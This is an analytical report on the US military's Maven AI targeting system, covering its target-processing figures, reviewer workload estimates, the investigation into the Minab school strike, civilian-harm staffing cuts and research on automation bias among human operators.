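In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Centcom's chief technology officer said Maven's algorithms had helped identify them. Airwars calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes.

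Practice seems to have made at least some users less careful. The journalist Katrina Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came to trust it, and was eventually clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared (GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026)). He had little insight into why the software had chosen them. One soldier's experience does not show how common this is, but by 2003 Patriot crews had come to trust their computer in much the same way.

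Access has since spread well beyond the units in the early exercises. The Marine Corps gave dozens of units access and training in August 2025, and by the following summer about 5,500 Marines were using Maven in a single month. Under a licence agreed on 1 October 2026, every Marine command, including the reserves, can have accounts. Terrill mentions a training summit, materials on a secure website and advice that each command appoint someone to lead the introduction of Maven. An implementation plan was to follow separately. He does not mention a test that Marines must pass before using the software, and Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to certify Maven's users.

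Many of these Marines will never choose a target. The Corps also uses a Maven application for routine situation reports, a task that requires much less training than targeting. A command that gives everyone the same short introduction could leave its few targeting staff underprepared.

### Targets processed and targets struck

An official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven until 2026, gave the best-known figures for its speed. These are the numbers of targets the staff could process in a day, not the numbers the military attacked. Steckler reports these figures and the total for the first 38 days of the war.

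| Measure | Targets a day |
|---|---|
| Processed before computer vision, software that recognises objects in images | Fewer than 100 |
| Processed with computer vision | 1,000 |
| Processed after Claude joined the system | 5,000 |
| Struck in the first 24 hours in Iran | More than 1,000 |
| Struck on average over the first 96 hours | About 500 |
| Struck on average over the first 38 days | About 342 |

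The last figure is the 13,000 targets struck divided by 38 days. At 5,000 targets a day, the staff could in theory have processed 190,000 in that time, and the military struck about 7 per cent of that number. So the supply of possible targets probably did not limit the campaign after the first day. Aircraft, missiles and the choice of what was worth attacking must have mattered more.

This weakens the argument for processing targets as fast as possible. Speed helps against a missile launcher that will move in ten minutes, but it helps little against a building that has stood for a decade. It is also unclear whether "processed" means fully assessed or merely added to a list. If the locations were only listed, checking 5,000 of them would still take time.

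The figure of 5,000 may also be out of date. After a dispute over limits on how the military could use Claude, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its AI plans. Michael said it had not been hard to stop using the company's models. Nobody has said publicly whether Maven is as fast with a different model or makes the same kinds of mistakes.

### How long checking takes

Suppose that one person needs 30 minutes to check one candidate target. The number of eight-hour shifts needed each day is:

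shifts = candidates × minutes per check ÷ 480

This gives 62.5 shifts for 1,000 candidates and 312.5 for 5,000. If each person spends 34 hours a week at the post, a headquarters would need about 103 people to check 1,000 candidates every day and 515 to check 5,000. Checking only the 342 targets a day that the military struck would take about 21 shifts, or 35 people.

The half hour is an assumption. Checking an isolated radar station might take five minutes, while checking a compound in a city, with several intelligence reports to compare, might take a day. A target may also need a second check just before the attack. A source told The Intercept (2026) that under the standard procedure, staff corroborate the intelligence and then assess the target and nearby civilians as close to real time as possible.

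The Pentagon has not published how long anyone spent reviewing targets in Iran. Officials involved in the Minab inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven had reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes (*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). That work involves compiling a list and comparing it with the aims of the operation, so the figure does not show that anyone approved a target after a few minutes' thought.

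The only published review time comes from Israel's war in Gaza. Kane and Chaudhry cite an investigation by +972 Magazine, which reported that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system flagged as a suspected militant. The Israeli military disputes parts of that account. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 names in less than six hours, so a force can keep human review in the process without hiring many reviewers.

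American intelligence officials have said they want Maven's users to make "1,000 high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. If each decision took 30 minutes of human work, that would require 500 people working at once. Either the officials expect software to do nearly all of the checking, or the decisions are much simpler than approving an attack.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh school on the morning of 28 February. Reports of the death toll differ. Kane and Chaudhry give 156, including 120 children. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives at least 175. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that President Trump suggested Iran was responsible, but that weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran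 does not have. Officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and US databases still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff fed that entry into Maven with other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. The officials said a series of failures led to the attack.

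| Failure reported | Evidence | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Old database entry | Satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017 | Why nobody corrected it |
| Lost warning | An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Whether the planners could have found the note |
| Hurried planning | The order for a very large first attack left less time to settle the targets | How long anyone spent on this one |
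| Too much trust in Maven | Some Centcom staff expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence | Why they expected this, and whether they handled this target |
| No civilian-harm review | Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one and had no part in the planning | Whether a review would have raised doubts |

The old database entry is the best documented of these, since anyone can look at the satellite images. The rest depend largely on unnamed officials describing a report that the public cannot read. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, citing The New York Times, reports that targeting staff relied on images about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the other details, because seven years before the attack was 2019, when the walls had been up for two years, and an image from 2018 already shows a football pitch and play markings.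 Either the staff's images were older than reported, or they showed the school without making clear what it was.

Nothing published so far shows that Maven or Claude misidentified the building. The accuracy figures from 2024 have little bearing on the case, because they measure how well software recognises objects in images, and this site came from an existing database. Palantir said it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. The United States made a similar mistake without AI in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because the databases used to check for such errors still had the embassy's old address.

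However, even if people were to blame, their mistake may have been in how they used the software. An officer who wrongly expects Maven to flag an old entry is making a human mistake that he could not have made without Maven. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often develop beliefs about such tools that differ from what the contracts say. New users could learn in a few minutes which checks the software does and does not perform. If the officials are right, some Centcom staff either never had that lesson or had forgotten it.

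Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. The expectation that Maven will spot old intelligence is therefore now partly correct, and staff will need to learn what the function misses.

### Staff who look for civilians

The Biden administration built up civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. The teams mapped where civilians lived and worked, estimated who might be present and suggested ways to attack that were less dangerous to them. Hegseth cut several of the teams by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people in all. No comparable figures are public for the lawyers who reviewed targets in Iran, though Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has not expanded its legal staff to match its growing use of AI.

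Reviewing 1,000 first-day targets at 30 minutes each would have taken 500 hours. Centcom's original team of ten could have done this in less than two weeks if they had set aside other work, but the one remaining person would have needed about three months. Even the full team would have had to start before the attack. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI*, which retells a Washington Post report, officials had been developing possible targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack.

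Maven's speed does not explain why nobody from the civilian-harm team looked at the school. The team's reviews were routine but not compulsory, and Centcom had left the team out of the planning. Ten people could have checked about 800 of the roughly 2,400 targets that the military later struck each week, and they could have given priority to buildings in towns. It is uncertain whether a reviewer would have recognised the school, but one who looked at a recent image probably would have, because the school was operating openly.

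### The unpublished investigation

The Pentagon began a full investigation of the strike in March. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In September, officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been almost complete for several months. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon meant to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Later that month, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), retelling Bloomberg, said the report would come out after the midterms at the earliest. The cause of the strike was still unpublished on 22 November, according to an Atlantic article retold in 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий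 завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime, and said that the US failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, saying it had achieved nothing for human rights. The UN finding concerns the duty to verify a target, which applies whether a person or a computer proposed it.

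### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have studied over-reliance on automated aids since the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that usually warned them of problems. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who had only the instruments.

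Researchers call this an error of omission: a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine. Skitka's team tested a remedy in 2000 by teaching some participants about automation bias. The lesson reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, and two people working together did no better than one. These results are discouraging for a targeting staff, because trusting a database entry that Maven has not flagged is an error of omission.

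Professional expertise only partly protects people from following wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly, and the most experienced 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20 and 46 per cent, so even the most experienced radiologists got most of those scans wrong.

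The largest study with a military theme is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system, and varied how competent they said the adviser was. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew the most.

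This suggests that a short introductory course could do harm by making staff confident before they understand the software. But Horowitz and Kahn compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, and who may have differed in other ways, rather than assigning anyone to a course. Their participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, so the effect on trained targeting officers could be smaller or larger.

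Letting trainees see a system fail looks more promising than lecturing them. In a 2008 experiment, Juliane Bahner and colleagues let some engineering students see an automated aid fail during training and only told others that it might. The students who had seen it fail checked its later advice more thoroughly, but this did not eliminate the problem. Hawley's trial course for Patriot crews deliberately used difficult cases for a similar reason. A Maven course could do the same by including old entries in its practice lists.

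### Chatbots for military staff

In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gave about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to Google's Gemini chatbot, and offered them free training. Models from other companies followed, and on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight. President Trump's June memorandum also required the Pentagon to produce an AI curriculum by early October, at least several months after the chatbots reached staff.

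Most of this work is far from the battlefield. Sergeant Major Andrew Krogman, the senior enlisted member of US Special Operations Command, wants AI to take over administrative tasks. Officials say Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. Reading them at one minute a page would take 12,500 eight-hour shifts, so most would go unread without software.

Office tools can still affect operations. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads Air Force Special Operations Command, told Congress that his troops used AI "bots" during the Iran war to convert top secret intelligence to the lower secret classification within seconds, so that drone operators could see it. A mistake in the conversion could expose a source or remove the sentence telling the operator how uncertain a report was.

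Chatbot errors can also be hard to notice, because false statements read as smoothly as true ones. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark called HalluLens, on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. Summarising a document the user supplies is usually easier than answering from memory, so those rates should not be applied to every task. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon has too few operators trained to catch false answers.

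### Human judgment at every level

Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, said in May 2026 that troops "have to be very careful" about how they use AI in lethal operations. He can imagine AI choosing targets one day, but only if people are confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend". A Pentagon official, asked about these remarks, said the department was concentrating on practical tools that help troops find, and therefore strike, targets more quickly.

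Officials also say that people remain in charge. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One, and Michael said in November that "we have to have appropriate human judgment at every level. Period." People may well remain in charge, and the attack on Minab does not contradict this, because analysts, planners and commanders all helped approve that target. They apparently lacked correct information about the building, and perhaps the time to look for it.

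The Pentagon could give better evidence of human judgment by publishing how long reviewers spend on each target and how many they reject. Kreps proposes that every AI-assisted recommendation carry a record of the time, the software version and the supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision. Even with such records, a low rejection rate could mean that the target list was accurate or that reviewers were not checking it. Kreps also suggests giving several units the same data in an exercise and comparing what they do. If the organisers listed a few schools as barracks, they could count how many of these errors each unit caught before approving the strikes.
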